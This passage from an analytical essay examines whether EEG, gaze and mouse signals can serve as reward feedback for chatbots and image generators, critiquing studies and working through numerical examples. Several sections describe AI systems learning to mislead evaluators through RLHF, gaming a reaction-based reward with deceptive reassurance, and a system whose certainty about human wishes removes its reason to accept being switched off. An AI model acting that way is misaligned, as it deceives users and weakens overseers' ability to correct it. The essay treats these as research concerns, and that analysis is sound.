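In the complete system, if the decoder estimates at least a 50% chance that the user is satisfied, the system stops. Otherwise, a vision-language model criticises the image and rewrites the prompt, and the image generator tries again, up to five times. The EEG is used only to decide whether to stop or continue.

The researchers tested the system with seven image generators. Five people rated the results by hand, and it is unclear from the paper whether they were also the people whose EEG controlled the system. The table gives the share of satisfactory images for four of the generators. The last column shows the expected result if the decoder judged 80% of images correctly but rewriting the prompt made no difference, so that every new image had the same chance of success as the first.

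| Image generator | First image | With the EEG system | Calculated, without better prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 28% | 10% |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39% | 80% | 70% |
| GPT-4o Image | 65% | 92% | 88% |
| Seedream 4.0 | 58% | 95% | 84% |

A fairly accurate gate that chose among repeated attempts could account for most of the improvement with GPT-4o Image, but most of the improvement with Stable Diffusion XL must have come from something else, probably the rewritten prompts. The calculation overstates what the gate could achieve, because a prompt that fails once is likely to fail again. The EEG's contribution cannot be determined from the results, because the only baseline is the first image, which had neither a gate nor a rewritten prompt.

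Quality rose steadily over five rounds of feedback, which the researchers take as a sign that the EEG guides the improvement. A vision-language model that corrected one fault per round would produce the same pattern without EEG. One of the two measures that rose was an automatic score for how well the image matches the prompt, which suggests that a computer could also have decided when to stop.

Some of the reported success rates also look too high given the decoder's accuracy. With Seedream 4.0, 42% of the first images were unsatisfactory. A gate that wrongly accepted 20% of those would end about 8% of all attempts with a bad first image, so the success rate could not exceed about 92% even if every later image were perfect, yet the reported rate is 95%. Chance could explain the gap, or the decoder may have been more accurate in this test, but the paper does not report its accuracy there.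 An appendix also gives success rates of around 70–75% for the strongest generators, which match neither the rates for their first images nor those for their final ones.

During training, the researchers found the right two seconds of EEG by counting back from a button press. The paper does not explain how the system would find them for its intended users, such as someone with ALS who can't press a button. A fixed delay after the image appears might work, but people take different amounts of time to decide. None of the ten volunteers had a motor impairment.

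### The comparisons that are still missing

A convincing experiment would use judgements that differ between readers. People could read a chatbot's answers without rating them, then later rate a random selection. These ratings would serve as the labels. Because readers would sometimes disagree about the same answer, no model given only the text could predict every label, and the EEG might add useful information.

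The researchers would then train several versions of the same decoder. A text-only version, which should be the strongest text model available, would show how much the answer alone reveals. For images, the equivalent model would receive the picture and the prompt. A version that receives only EEG would show whether the recordings carry any information by themselves. Another version would receive the text with shuffled EEG, which consists of real recordings attached to the wrong answers. Shuffled EEG is a better control than random noise because it has the same rhythms, blinks and differences between people as the real data, and lacks only the connection to what the person was reading.

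Researchers could also swap recordings between two people who read the same answer but disagreed about it. If the decoder predicts Anna's rating equally well from Ben's EEG, it has detected something about the text, such as a rare word or a difficult sentence, rather than Anna's opinion.

The test should use both new people and new answers. Harada and Oseki tested on new sentences but not new readers, and Gherman and Zander tested each decoder on the person whose data trained it. A decoder that needs calibration could still receive a little data from each new person, as long as the text-only version gets the same person's ratings. Otherwise, an apparent benefit from EEG could come from knowing more about that person's tastes.

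If text alone predicted 70% of judgements and adding EEG raised this to 73%, such a test would need about 3,500 independent judgements per decoder to detect the difference reliably. Testing both decoders on the same judgements would reduce this number, but the roughly 30 test trials per person in Gherman and Zander's study would still be far too few for comparing individuals.

Better decoding would also have to lead to a better model. Researchers could train one policy on each kind of feedback, including the shuffled EEG, and ask new people to compare the results without knowing which was which. For a live system like the image generator, the simplest control is to rewrite the prompt a fixed number of times without a gate. A stricter control would use stop decisions from another participant's session, so the system would stop as often but not in response to its current user. Volunteers who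 can move their hands could also control the gate with a button, which would show how much accuracy the system loses by reading their EEG instead.

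## What the decoded signal measures, and whose judgement it reflects

Suppose Nora, who has type 1 diabetes, asks a chatbot whether she can stop taking insulin because her blood sugar has been normal for a month. The correct answer is no, because the insulin is what keeps her blood sugar normal, and without it she could become dangerously ill within days. But she was hoping for a yes, and an EEG cap might well record a strong response as she reads the answer. A developer who has only the recording would have to guess whether she thinks the chatbot is wrong or believes it and wishes it weren't true.

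Reverse inference is reasoning from a brain response back to a mental state. *The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error* notes that studies of social decisions have relied on it, for example by treating a more negative wave after an unfair outcome as a sign that the person valued the outcome less. The inference is risky when other mental states can produce the same wave.

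Suppose Nora disapproves of 5 sentences in every 100, is surprised or upset by another 25 that she accepts, and reads the other 70 calmly. Suppose also that the response follows 70% of the sentences she disapproves of, 50% of the surprising or upsetting ones and 10% of the rest. It will appear after about 23 of every 100 sentences, and she will disapprove of only 3.5 of those, or 15%. A perfect decoder wouldn't change this figure, because the response it detects would still follow many sentences she accepts.

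### Bad news and surprising news

Researchers still dispute whether the negative wave after feedback reflects bad outcomes or surprising ones. Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016) argued for surprising outcomes in *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, but *Action or Stimulus* (2026) describes the exact nature of the wave as unclear.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure the wave. According to *The impact of emotional feedback in learning easy and difficult tasks*, its average voltage over a stretch of time differs between good and bad feedback. But studies that measure the distance from one peak to the next consistently find that it tracks expectation. The same recording could therefore seem to show whether the feedback was good or bad, or whether it was expected, depending on the measure. The weights a decoder learns similarly affect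 which of these it picks up, and its developers may not know which.

The choice would change what the chatbot learns from Nora. In this example, being able to stop insulin has a value of 1 and having to continue has a value of 0. If she thinks she has an 80% chance of being able to stop, her expected value is 0.8. A "no" then produces a prediction error of −0.8, and a false "yes" produces an error of +0.2. The table compares her with a patient who expects bad news.

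| Expected chance of stopping | Error after the correct "no" | Error after the false "yes" | Winner if training penalises bad news | Winner if training penalises surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.8 | +0.2 | False answer | False answer |
| 10% | −0.1 | +0.9 | False answer | Correct answer |

A chatbot trained on the signed error would learn to give good news, and one trained to minimise surprise would learn to tell people what they already believe. The correct answer scores highest only when the patient had already guessed it.

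Preparing Nora for the answer might change her response without changing the facts. *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* examines whether the wave depends on what people already suspect about their performance, or only on the size of their error, even when they know they made it. If suspicion matters, a sentence such as "This may not be what you were hoping to hear" could soften the response to the "no" that follows. It would be good for a chatbot to learn to add such a warning, as long as it still says no.

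### Importance and topic

A strong response can also mean that something matters to the reader. Gherman and Zander cite an EEG study by Gantman and colleagues (2020) in which moral words produced a larger late positive potential than other words, even after the researchers controlled for how emotional and how pleasant the words were. Moral words seem to catch people's attention partly because they are moral. But the larger response doesn't show whether the reader agrees with them, and Gherman and Zander's own decoder did no better than chance at telling agreement from disagreement.

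For Nora, the words "for life" matter a great deal. If the developer counted a sign of importance as approval, the chatbot would learn to write dramatic sentences about comas and kidney failure, and if the developer counted it as disapproval, the chatbot would learn to leave out warnings that patients need. Gherman and Zander suggest a gentler use, in which the system learns that a subject is sensitive for this user and perhaps changes its tone. This is much easier to defend because the signal doesn't have to show who is right.

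In Brandenburg University of Technology's *A cartoon vision became research*, Zander similarly says his decoders can determine with high accuracy whether someone understands something, is surprised or is reacting emotionally. None of these is approval. In his example, a person says "I'm feeding my cat" while their brain signals show joy, so the AI learns that the person enjoys feeding the cat. That signal would not show whether the AI's reply about the cat was any good.

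Some of Nora's reaction may have nothing to do with the answer. She might tense up whenever she reads the word "insulin", including in her own question. Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes this effect only if both mention insulin equally often. An evasive answer about healthy eating in general would produce less tension and could score higher as a result.

Researchers could test for this with sentences that differ in one word, such as "Your need for insulin is permanent" and "Your need for insulin is temporary". A decoder that gives both the same score is responding to the topic. People without diabetes could read the sentences too, which would help separate reactions to the claim from reactions to its personal consequences. Poole and Lee also suggest recording where people look, because a brain response may come from something unrelated in view.

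### Attention, boredom and silence

Most systems that learn from error responses also have to interpret their absence. Poole and Lee write that a system can treat a missing response as no feedback, or presume that the person approves until their brain activity indicates otherwise. They compare the second option to the legal presumption of innocence. Many of the robot experiments chose that option and gave the machine a reward of +1 whenever the decoder found no error.

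The decoded signal can track a chatbot's errors while the person reading is paying close attention. Suppose a decoder detects 70% of the errors that a reader named Nora notices, and also flags 10% of the sentences in which she notices no error. If she notices 90% of the false sentences she reads, the decoder flags 64% of them. Two hours later she is tired and notices half, so the decoder flags 40%. The chatbot then seems to have cut its errors by more than a third, even though it is no more accurate than before.

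Boredom may make the decoded signal less reliable. Santaniello and colleagues suggest that low engagement may have reduced signal quality in some of the Tufts watching tasks. They also asked participants about sleep and caffeine, which could affect the results. A chatbot trained on this signal could be rewarded for dull text, because a false claim in the sixth paragraph of a long, tedious answer may produce no error response if Nora has started to skim.

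Treating the lack of a detected reaction as no feedback avoids directly rewarding dull text. A developer could also estimate attention from the EEG and discard data from periods when the reader's mind wandered. But the remaining data would come mostly from passages that held the reader's attention, so the chatbot would get little guidance on the others.

### Labels that leave out the watcher

A separate problem with the Tufts decoders is that their labels were based on how well the agent performed, not on what the watchers thought of it. If someone liked a slow, cautious landing but the researchers' reference policies would have acted differently, that person's brain activity would still be labelled as a reaction to poor performance. In the steering tasks, the labels were based on the participants' own moves. People found steering more demanding than watching in nearly every respect, so those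 decoders may partly have detected effort or frustration.

The medical equivalent would be a decoder that learns to predict doctors' verdicts from patients' EEG. If correct answers about insulin often cause dread, the decoder might learn to associate dread with correctness. The answer Nora needs would then score well, but training on these scores would reward the chatbot for frightening people. The scores would also be estimates of the doctors' opinions, which the developer could get more accurately by asking the doctors.

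High scores on the original task wouldn't reveal this problem. Poole and Lee point out that a misaligned agent can improve on standard performance measures without doing the task as the person intended, and that few studies measure alignment separately.

### Should a first reaction count?

Even if a decoder detected disapproval perfectly, a developer would still have to decide whether to act on it. People who rate answers may be polite, follow guidelines they privately dislike, or want to appear fair. Zander Labs complains that ratings depend on evaluators' motivations and biases, and hopes to capture their "initial subconscious reactions" as well. On this view, Nora's involuntary reaction to a patronising sentence is better evidence than the four stars she gives the answer afterwards.

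Some moral psychology supports taking quick reactions seriously. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Jonathan Haidt argued that moral judgements usually come from fast intuitions and that people mostly think of reasons afterwards to justify them. If so, an annotator's initial feeling may reflect their judgement more faithfully than their careful explanation does. But Haidt was describing how people judge, so his argument doesn't show that their fast judgements are good.

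Other research suggests that people can overrule a strong first reaction. In *The Neural Bases of Cognitive Conflict and Control in Moral Judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2004) scanned people's brains as they considered dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to stop enemy soldiers from finding and killing the baby and everyone else in the group. Difficult dilemmas produced more activity in areas linked to reasoning and control, including the anterior cingulate cortex. Some of the control areas were also more active when people accepted the harm to save more lives. Many researchers believe the anterior cingulate also produces the brain's error response, so a decoder might mistake a hard decision for a detected error. This experiment didn't test that possibility.

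A first reaction can also reflect prejudice. Cunningham and colleagues (2004), in *Separable Neural Components in the Processing of Black and White Faces*, showed white participants faces for either 30 or 525 milliseconds. At 30 milliseconds, the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded more strongly to black faces than to white ones. At 525 milliseconds, the difference was much smaller, and frontal areas linked to control were more active for black faces. The study was small, and scalp EEG can hardly detect activity in the amygdala, but the results illustrate how a first reaction can differ from the response after a person has had time to regulate it.

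Suppose a chatbot quotes two equally qualified doctors in separate answers, and Nora reacts slightly worse to the doctor with a foreign name. She notices this, thinks it unfair and rates the answers equally. Training the chatbot on her first reaction instead of her ratings would teach it a prejudice that she had rejected. Gherman and Zander's decoders used EEG from 200 to 800 milliseconds after a word, which leaves little time to reconsider a first reaction. They also mention research that found differences in brain activity between implicit and explicit moral reasoning, so a decoder calibrated on people who are deliberately judging statements may not work on people who are only reading.

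Supporters are aware of the question. *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals* (2026), an Existential Hope Podcast interview with Zander, includes a segment called "Should AI act on your first instinct?"

One experiment avoids the conflict by having people make their considered judgement first. Poole and Lee describe how Luo and colleagues (not the team that worked on noisy preference pairs) showed people two clips of a simulated robot and asked them to decide silently which was better. The computer then picked a clip at random, and an error response in the person's brain indicated that it had picked the wrong one. The decoder was only 67% accurate, yet the robots learned only slightly less well than robots trained on ordinary explicit choices. The brain response here reflects a decision the person has already made. But having to judge every pair removes the main attraction of passive feedback,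 and a click could record the same decision more reliably.

How much a person's immediate reaction should count depends on the question. Nora is the authority on whether a sentence confused her, and her immediate response may be more accurate than a rating she gives ten minutes later. Her reaction has no bearing on whether she needs insulin. On matters such as fairness or tact, her reaction might show that something deserves a second look, but there is little reason to let it overrule what she concludes after thinking it over.

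### Whose reactions train the system

The people in these experiments are far from representative of the public. The Tufts participants were all under 30, and Gherman and Zander's were like-minded students at one German university. Gherman and Zander also discarded the moral statements on which a participant was uncertain or disagreed with the expected view, about 17 of 160 trials per person. This made sense for testing a decoder, but a training project that did the same would remove much of the disagreement within a group already chosen for being like-minded.

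Equipment can exclude people too. EEG electrodes need good contact with the scalp, and standard caps often get poor contact through coarse, curly hair, which is common among people of African descent. Etienne and colleagues (2020), in *Novel Electrodes for Reliable EEG Recordings on Coarse and Curly Hair*, warn that researchers may discard the resulting recordings. They braided the hair in cornrows to expose the scalp and designed electrodes that the braids hold in place, which greatly improved contact. Dark hair and skin also absorb more of the light that fNIRS uses. A headband on the forehead avoids most of the hair, but skin pigment can still weaken the signal.

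Some people's signals are also hard to decode for reasons nobody can identify in advance. Poole and Lee report that in navigation experiments by Akinola and colleagues, robots generally learned better than the baseline when a person's decoder was more than 65% accurate, but results were mixed below that and worst near 60%. Researchers under pressure to produce results would be tempted to drop people whose signals are hard to decode.

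Keeping everyone doesn't guarantee equal influence. Suppose 30 readers want blunt medical answers and their decoders are 80% accurate, while 70 readers want gentle answers and their decoders are 60% accurate. Each reading is +1 or −1, so its average size is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 for the first 30 people and 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 for the other 70. The total score for a blunt answer is then

$$30 \times 0.6 - 70 \times 0.2 = 18 - 14 = +4$$

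The chatbot learns to be blunt although 70% of its readers want the opposite.

The correction for noisy rewards described earlier divides each person's readings by $m$, which here is 0.6 for an 80% accurate decoder and 0.2 for a 60% accurate one. This restores the correct average but increases the noise. A corrected reading has a variance of $(1-m^2)/m^2$, or about 1.8 for the more accurate decoder and 24 for the other. The usual statistical remedy is to weight each reading by the inverse of its variance, which would give someone with the 80% decoder 13.5 times as much influence as someone with the 60% decoder. That is sensible when everyone is measuring the same thing, such as the length of a table, but when people hold different opinions, it gives less weight to the opinions of those whose brains are harder to decode.

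A fairer method is to estimate each group's view separately and then combine the estimates according to the groups' sizes. But matching the precision of one reading from an 80% decoder takes 13.5 readings from a 60% decoder, and the extra sessions cost money. Some noise-reduction methods can make the result less fair. Poole and Lee review a robot-learning method by Wang and co-workers that puts feedback in a special store only when the system's confidence in it is high. This filter improved learning, but if it were applied across many annotators, it could store mostly the opinions of people whose signals decode well.

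Zander's group hopes to avoid much of this with what it calls universal classifiers, which the Brandenburg University of Technology article says work immediately with new users. The article gives no accuracy figures. An average wouldn't be enough, because developers would need to know the error rates for different groups of people and whether those groups also differ in their opinions.

### The claim that brain signals could solve alignment

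Zander argues in *Neuralink, Passive BCIs And The Future Of Neuroadaptive Technology* that brain signals could solve alignment. He writes that AI systems without a deeper understanding of people optimise narrow goals that conflict with broader human values. He argues that continuous access to a user's emotional and cognitive state would help a system follow both the literal task and what the person cares about.

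Contributors to AI safety forums have made a broader version of this case. A person who spends half an hour answering questions in an EEG cap produces far more data than one who only types, and some of it might reveal how they reached their answers. A system trained on both the answers and the brain data might learn to reason more like a person instead of only imitating the answers. Brain data might also separate reactions that a single score combines, such as when someone finds an answer funny and slightly disgusting but still approves of it. Few people could rate every sentence on 15 such scales. But researchers would first have to match each brain pattern to a feeling, presumably by asking people what they felt.

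*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, which summarises a two-hour meeting of 16 specialists, lists brain-based reward signals among six ways neurotechnology might help with alignment. One version would measure well-being across humanity with cheap headsets and train AI systems on the results. Another would let an AI system test people's reactions to actions it was considering.

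The argument about quantity is weaker than it looks, partly because of Zander's own reasoning. Zander says that in tasks such as moral reasoning, the brain condenses a lot of information into decisions at closer to 1 bit per second, and that most of the 10,000 bits per second Neuralink hopes to capture would be irrelevant or available elsewhere. At 1 bit per second, half an hour contains about 1,800 bits of decisive information. Existing decoders recover only a tiny part of the information they are designed to detect. At the 62% accuracy that Gherman and Zander's decoder reached on false statements, 160 statements would yield about 7 bits.

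Someone typing comments at 40 words a minute would write 1,200 words in half an hour, or roughly 7,000 bits by a common estimate of about one bit per letter. Much of this would be irrelevant, but the comments could explain why an answer was wrong. If the valuable information consists of condensed decisions, ratings already record many of them.

A deeper objection is that a system can know what people value without acting on it. A capable chatbot can already explain that most people don't want to be deceived. Making it honest when dishonesty would earn a higher reward is harder, and a more detailed record of people's values doesn't do that by itself. More data could even make a system harder to correct. In some theoretical designs, a system lets people switch it off because it is unsure what they want. If it becomes certain that it can predict their wishes, their attempt to stop it gives it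 no new information and no reason to comply. This problem applies to any accurate source of data about people, unless the design gives the system some other reason to accept correction.

In quick rankings of six broad ideas, participants in the 2023 workshop judged that the approaches with the greatest potential impact were the least feasible and would take the longest, so they might arrive after very capable AI. Participants also worried that the technology could speed up AI capabilities more than it helped alignment. AE Studio, a consulting company that had invested its profits in brain-computer interfaces, later shifted towards direct alignment research because it expected advanced AI sooner. But it had planned to use the interfaces to enhance human abilities, which requires far more development than an EEG cap for annotators.

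### Errors that nobody notices

Neural feedback depends on what the reader notices, as the faint responses to unnoticed cursor errors suggested. Nora will react to a false claim about insulin only if she knows enough to suspect it.

Suppose a chatbot makes ten errors in a medical report, and patients notice six of them. Training on their neural responses can remove those six but not the other four, which receive the same reward as correct statements, or a higher one if they are comforting. Ratings have the same weakness, but raters can look things up, run a calculation or ask a specialist before they answer. A neural response within the first second reflects only what the person knew at that moment.

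The gap widens as AI systems become more capable than the people judging them. If someone can't follow a long proof, their brain won't produce an error response to a subtle flaw in it. A decoder might detect their confusion instead, but a difficult proof is confusing even when it is correct.

Training against imperfect judges can also make errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested models before and after ordinary training on human feedback. The training made the models better at convincing evaluators who had limited time to check their answers, but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' rate of approving wrong answers rose by about 24% for questions about long texts and 18% for programming. Brain recordings might not have helped, because evaluators who believe a wrong answer have no hidden disapproval to detect.

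### When the reaction becomes the target

A chatbot rewarded for calm reactions could learn to explain kindly why Nora still needs insulin. It could also learn to hide the "no" under five paragraphs of encouragement, or to stress that many people with diabetes manage without insulin, which is true of type 2 diabetes but dangerously misleading for her. All of these answers might reduce her response, and the reward wouldn't distinguish the kind explanation from the deceptive ones.

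Research on ordinary reward models suggests that this gets worse with more optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one model in place of true human preferences and trained a second, imperfect model to copy its judgements. They then selected answers that scored well on the copy. The true score followed a curve of the form

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

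where $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that the researchers fit to the data. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the true score rises to 2.5 at $d = 5$ and falls back to zero at $d = 10$, while the copy's score continues to rise. A reward model trained on decoded reactions would be a copy of a noisy measurement of something that is itself only loosely connected to approval, so the peak might come early.

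A reaction can improve without producing the outcome people want. *NeuroChat* (Baradari, Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutoring chatbot that adjusts its answers to the learner's engagement, as measured by EEG. In a small experiment with 24 participants, the chatbot increased both measured and self-reported engagement but had no immediate effect on how much people learned. A developer who looked only at the EEG would have judged it a better teacher. The chatbot adapted during the conversation and didn't train on the signal, and a longer test might have found a learning benefit.

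Zander hopes these signals will help with alignment, but he also warns about deliberate misuse. Foresight Institute's summary of his interview mentions the risk that social networks could exploit unconscious brain reactions to manipulate people, and The Existential Hope Podcast lists political opinions as the target. A signal that reveals what people feel before they can hide it could be used to serve them or to steer them. Since the signal doesn't determine how it is used, safeguards would have to come from the training objective and from the law, which a later section discusses.

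### Combining reactions with ratings and review

Supporters can accept most of these objections and still use neural feedback as one part of the reward. Suppose Nora reads an explanation and then rates the correct answer 1 and the false one 0, while her first reactions give them neural scores of −0.3 and +0.3. If the neural score has a weight of 0.5, the totals are 0.85 and 0.15, so the correct answer still scores higher. The neural score would matter mostly when the ratings are similar, such as for a blunt "no" and a kind one. But if a false answer fooled her into rating it as highly as the correct one, the neural score would decide between them, and it could easily favour the false one.

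A more cautious option is to use the brain signal only to choose passages for review and keep it out of the reward. If Nora's response rises sharply at "for life", the software marks the sentence for a doctor to check. The doctor confirms the fact and perhaps suggests a kinder wording, and the chatbot trains on the doctor's decision. The software doesn't have to tell surprise, fear and disapproval apart, because any of them can trigger a review. The most interesting passages may be those where Nora's rating doesn't match her reaction, because the reviewer can ask her what bothered her.

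With today's decoders, the savings would be modest, because when errors are rare, most flags are false alarms. If 1 sentence in 20 is wrong and the decoder is 62% accurate, a reviewer who reads flagged sentences would find about 1.6 times as many errors as one who reads the same number of random sentences. A language model that checks facts might do better at much lower cost. Reviewing only flagged passages would also let the chatbot keep making errors that don't bother anyone, so the doctor would have to check some unflagged sentences too, including reassuring ones.

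## Collecting neural feedback at scale

Developers train reward models on far more judgements than EEG laboratories usually record. In *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 8,161 comparisons of chatbot answers from OASST1 and 63,966 from UltraFeedback, both public collections. The factual task in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* produced 2,080 readings, from 13 people who each read 160 statements. A company that wanted millions of readings would need sensors that people can wear for a working day, and a reason to use them instead of asking people to click their ratings with a mouse.

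### Gel caps, dry electrodes and headbands

Gel electrodes give the cleanest EEG but take the most work. *Systematic Benchmarking of a Dry Electrode EEG Prototype* describes how someone has to prepare the skin, apply the gel, adjust each electrode until the contact is good, and clean up afterwards. This usually takes a trained technician. The gel also dries out during long sessions, and excess gel can run between neighbouring electrodes and connect them electrically.

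Dry electrodes press directly against the skin without gel, and test results vary on how much accuracy they lose. *A high-speed brain-computer interface (BCI) using dry EEG electrodes* describes a speller that identifies the letter a person is looking at. With 15 dry electrodes, it was right 76% of the time, though it worked well for some people and poorly for others. A separate study using gel reached 84% with 15 electrodes and 96% with 32. With 15 electrodes, the dry system produced 8.8 correct letters a minute and the gel system 20.7. The comparison slightly favours gel, because the 15-electrode gel figure comes from an analysis after the session, while the dry system worked live.

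*Evaluation of Different EEG Acquisition Systems*, a set of case studies, also found considerably lower accuracy for event-related potentials with dry electrodes. Zander and colleagues had earlier found only a slight, non-significant loss with a dry prototype. *The Dry Revolution* found that three types of dry electrode matched the signal quality of gel, and were quicker to fit and more comfortable. But that evaluation concerned the frequencies in the signal and mental states during tasks such as arithmetic, which a decoder can average over many seconds. A reaction to a false word lasts less than a second, so the less favourable results are probably the better guide for neural feedback.

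The prices and set-up times below are rough, and vary a lot between products.

| Sensor | Usual number of channels | Set-up | Price | Effect on decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gel cap | 32 to 64 | 30 minutes or more, plus hair washing | Tens of thousands of dollars | The standard for comparison |
| Dry cap | 8 to 32 | 5 to 15 minutes | About a thousand dollars to tens of thousands | From no significant loss to a large one |
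| Ear or forehead sensors | 2 to 10 | A minute or two | A few hundred dollars for a consumer headband | Unclear for reactions to text |

A device with few channels can still work, since Wyman and Hirshfield detected error responses well with three electrodes. The position of the electrodes matters more than their number. EEG measures the difference in voltage between two places, and two sensors behind the same ear pick up nearly the same signal from the top of the head, so most of it cancels out. A forehead sensor is close to the eyes and the muscles used in frowning, which add noise, and far from the centre and back of the scalp, where the N400 and P600 are strongest.

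### Usable labels per hour

The timings in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* allow a rough estimate of how fast people could produce labels. An eight-word statement took about 13.6 seconds: 6.2 for the first seven words (if they average five letters), 0.5 for a cross on the screen, 1.5 for the last word, up to 3 for the answer and 2.4 for a pause. Without the answer it would take 10.6 seconds. For a paid visit of $T$ hours,

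$$\text{labels per paid hour} = \frac{T-L}{T}\times\frac{3600}{s}\times(1-d)$$

where $L$ is the time lost to set-up, calibration and breaks, $s$ is the number of seconds per statement and $d$ is the share of readings that the researchers discard. The table assumes a four-hour visit and compares EEG with simply pressing a button after each statement.

| | Gel cap | Dry cap | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
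| Set-up and cleaning (assumed) | 45 min | 10 min | 0 |
| Calibration on 160 statements | 36 min | 36 min | 0 |
| Breaks (assumed) | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| Seconds per statement | 10.6 | 10.6 | 13.6 |
| Discarded (assumed) | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Labels per paid hour | 165 | 210 | 232 |
| Accuracy | 62% | Unknown | 94% |

The button's accuracy comes from the same experiment, in which participants misjudged or were unsure about 5.7% of the factual statements. The 62% for EEG excludes those statements, so it is more likely too high than too low. Routine collection would also lose readings to movement and wandering attention, which is the reason for the assumed 10%.

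The number of labels is similar in all three columns, but the amount of information per label differs. A reading at 62% accuracy carries about 0.04 bits and a button press at 94.3% about 0.68, so an hour with the gel cap yields about 7 bits and an hour with the button about 159. Producing 8,000 true-or-false labels that are each about 95% reliable would take some 45 EEG readings per label, or around 2,200 paid hours. Single button presses would be nearly as reliable and would take 35 hours. Training can tolerate noisy labels, so the ratio of about 23 to 1 in bits is a fairer comparison than the ratio in hours.

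The dry cap produces 27% more labels than the gel cap because it takes less time to fit. By the same measure of information, that advantage disappears if accuracy falls from 62% to below about 60.6%. A company would also save the technician's wages, so it might accept a somewhat larger drop in accuracy, but probably not one as large as the speller's.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, paid online workers $1.60 or $2 for a ten-minute task in which they compared two chatbot answers and searched the internet to check them. At the higher rate, $12 an hour, an EEG reading would cost about 7 cents before equipment and technicians, and 45 readings would cost about $3.30. A button press would cost 5 cents. Workers who compare whole answers produce fewer labels. They would complete six an hour at ten minutes each, or 52 per paid hour if we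 assume that a comparison takes one minute and that they have the same breaks. But the ten-minute comparisons reflect what workers learned from their searches, which neither a quick click nor an EEG reading can supply.

AI feedback is cheaper still. If a language model reads 1,500 tokens (short pieces of text) to compare two answers and writes 100, at assumed prices of $1 and $5 per million tokens, the comparison costs a fifth of a cent. A developer can also run thousands of comparisons at once. However, Harada and Oseki cite three studies in which the rate of disagreement between AI judges and people reached 10%, 22% and 46%.

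EEG would look better if people could read normally, with an eye tracker to match responses to words and a decoder that needed no calibration. At four words a second, with 10 minutes of set-up, the same breaks and a fifth of the readings discarded, an annotator would produce about 9,600 word readings per paid hour. If every reading were independent, these would carry roughly 80 bits if one word in 20 were wrong, but only about 8 if one in 200 were. At the lower error rate, an annotator marking wrong words with a mouse would need to click only about 72 times in an hour of reading, so EEG saves less effort as the chatbot improves. EEG is probably more useful for recording reactions that people would never bother to mark, such as mild confusion.

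### Mouse movements, edits and gaze

Chatbot companies already have cheaper sources of implicit feedback that don't require users to wear a device. According to Chang and colleagues, only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Search engines solved a similar problem by learning from clicks on results, but people seldom click on links in a chatbot's answer. Researchers have instead trained language models on users' follow-up messages, the text they copy and the edits they make. An edit can be especially informative because it can both identify a mistake and supply the correction, as when someone changes "Sydney" to "Canberra" before pasting an answer into an email.

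Facial expressions are another option, since most laptops have a camera. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui and colleagues used viewers' facial reactions to infer how well a simulated agent was doing. But people reading alone often make no expression, and they can suppress the ones they do make.

Chang and colleagues tested whether mouse movements and gaze could help predict which chatbot answers people prefer in real conversations. Online workers asked chatbots about topics they had chosen, compared pairs of answers and let the website record their mouse position and, through a webcam, roughly where they were looking. The answers came from good models and rarely contained obvious errors, so preferences were hard to predict from the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the preferred answer 53% of the time, and reward models trained on the text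 did so about 55% of the time. A classifier that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. Its accuracy was 63% without gaze data and 61% without mouse data. The mouse data helped partly because people have to scroll through long answers, and their scrolling shows how far they have read.

The true improvement is probably smaller than nine percentage points. The researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements using the whole dataset, including the comparisons on which they later tested the classifier. This tends to inflate accuracy. With all the measurements, the classifier was right 61% of the time.

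They also used the predictions to train eight small language models, and an AI judge scored the results from 1 to 10. Training on the text model's predictions raised the average score by 0.12. Training on the classifier's predictions raised it by 0.35 without gaze and 0.19 with gaze. Adding a signal that slightly improves prediction can evidently still reduce the gain from training, which could happen with EEG too.

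Most gaze-based reward models use no gaze recordings from the people who gave the ratings. *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024) describes GazeReward, which uses a separate model, trained on gaze recordings of other people reading, to predict how long a reader would look at each word. The reward model receives these predictions along with the text. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 70.2% on the OASST1 dataset and from 54.7% to 62.3% on the HelpSteer2 dataset. The test sets had 416 and 364 comparisons, so the gains amount to about 18 and 28 more correct choices.

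Lee and colleagues modified GazeReward to account for readers also taking in words next to the one they are looking at, particularly those to the right. They spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours and let the system learn how far to spread it. With Llama-3-8B, accuracy on OASST1 rose to 74.8%, from 69.2% for the original GazeReward. Because the original also used gaze, this gain is not an improvement over text alone. Spreading the time equally in both directions gave 74.2%, so most of the benefit may come from smoothing out noisy predictions rather than from copying human attention.

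Brain data would have to improve on a model that already has the text and the same reader's mouse movements and gaze. No study of neural feedback for language models seems to have made this comparison. The comparison matters because a decoder could easily take its information from the voltages that eye movements produce. Harada and Oseki, for example, calculated the EEG features for each word over the time the reader spent looking at it, so the features may contain some information about gaze. A version with gaze but no EEG would show whether the brain signal added anything.

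### Predicted brain responses

Researchers can now predict EEG much as they predict gaze. *Concept2Brain* (Santos-Mayo, Gilbert and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, July 2026) presents a model that generates the EEG response to a picture or text. The team trained it on 129-channel recordings from 88 people who had viewed a total of 360 photographs.

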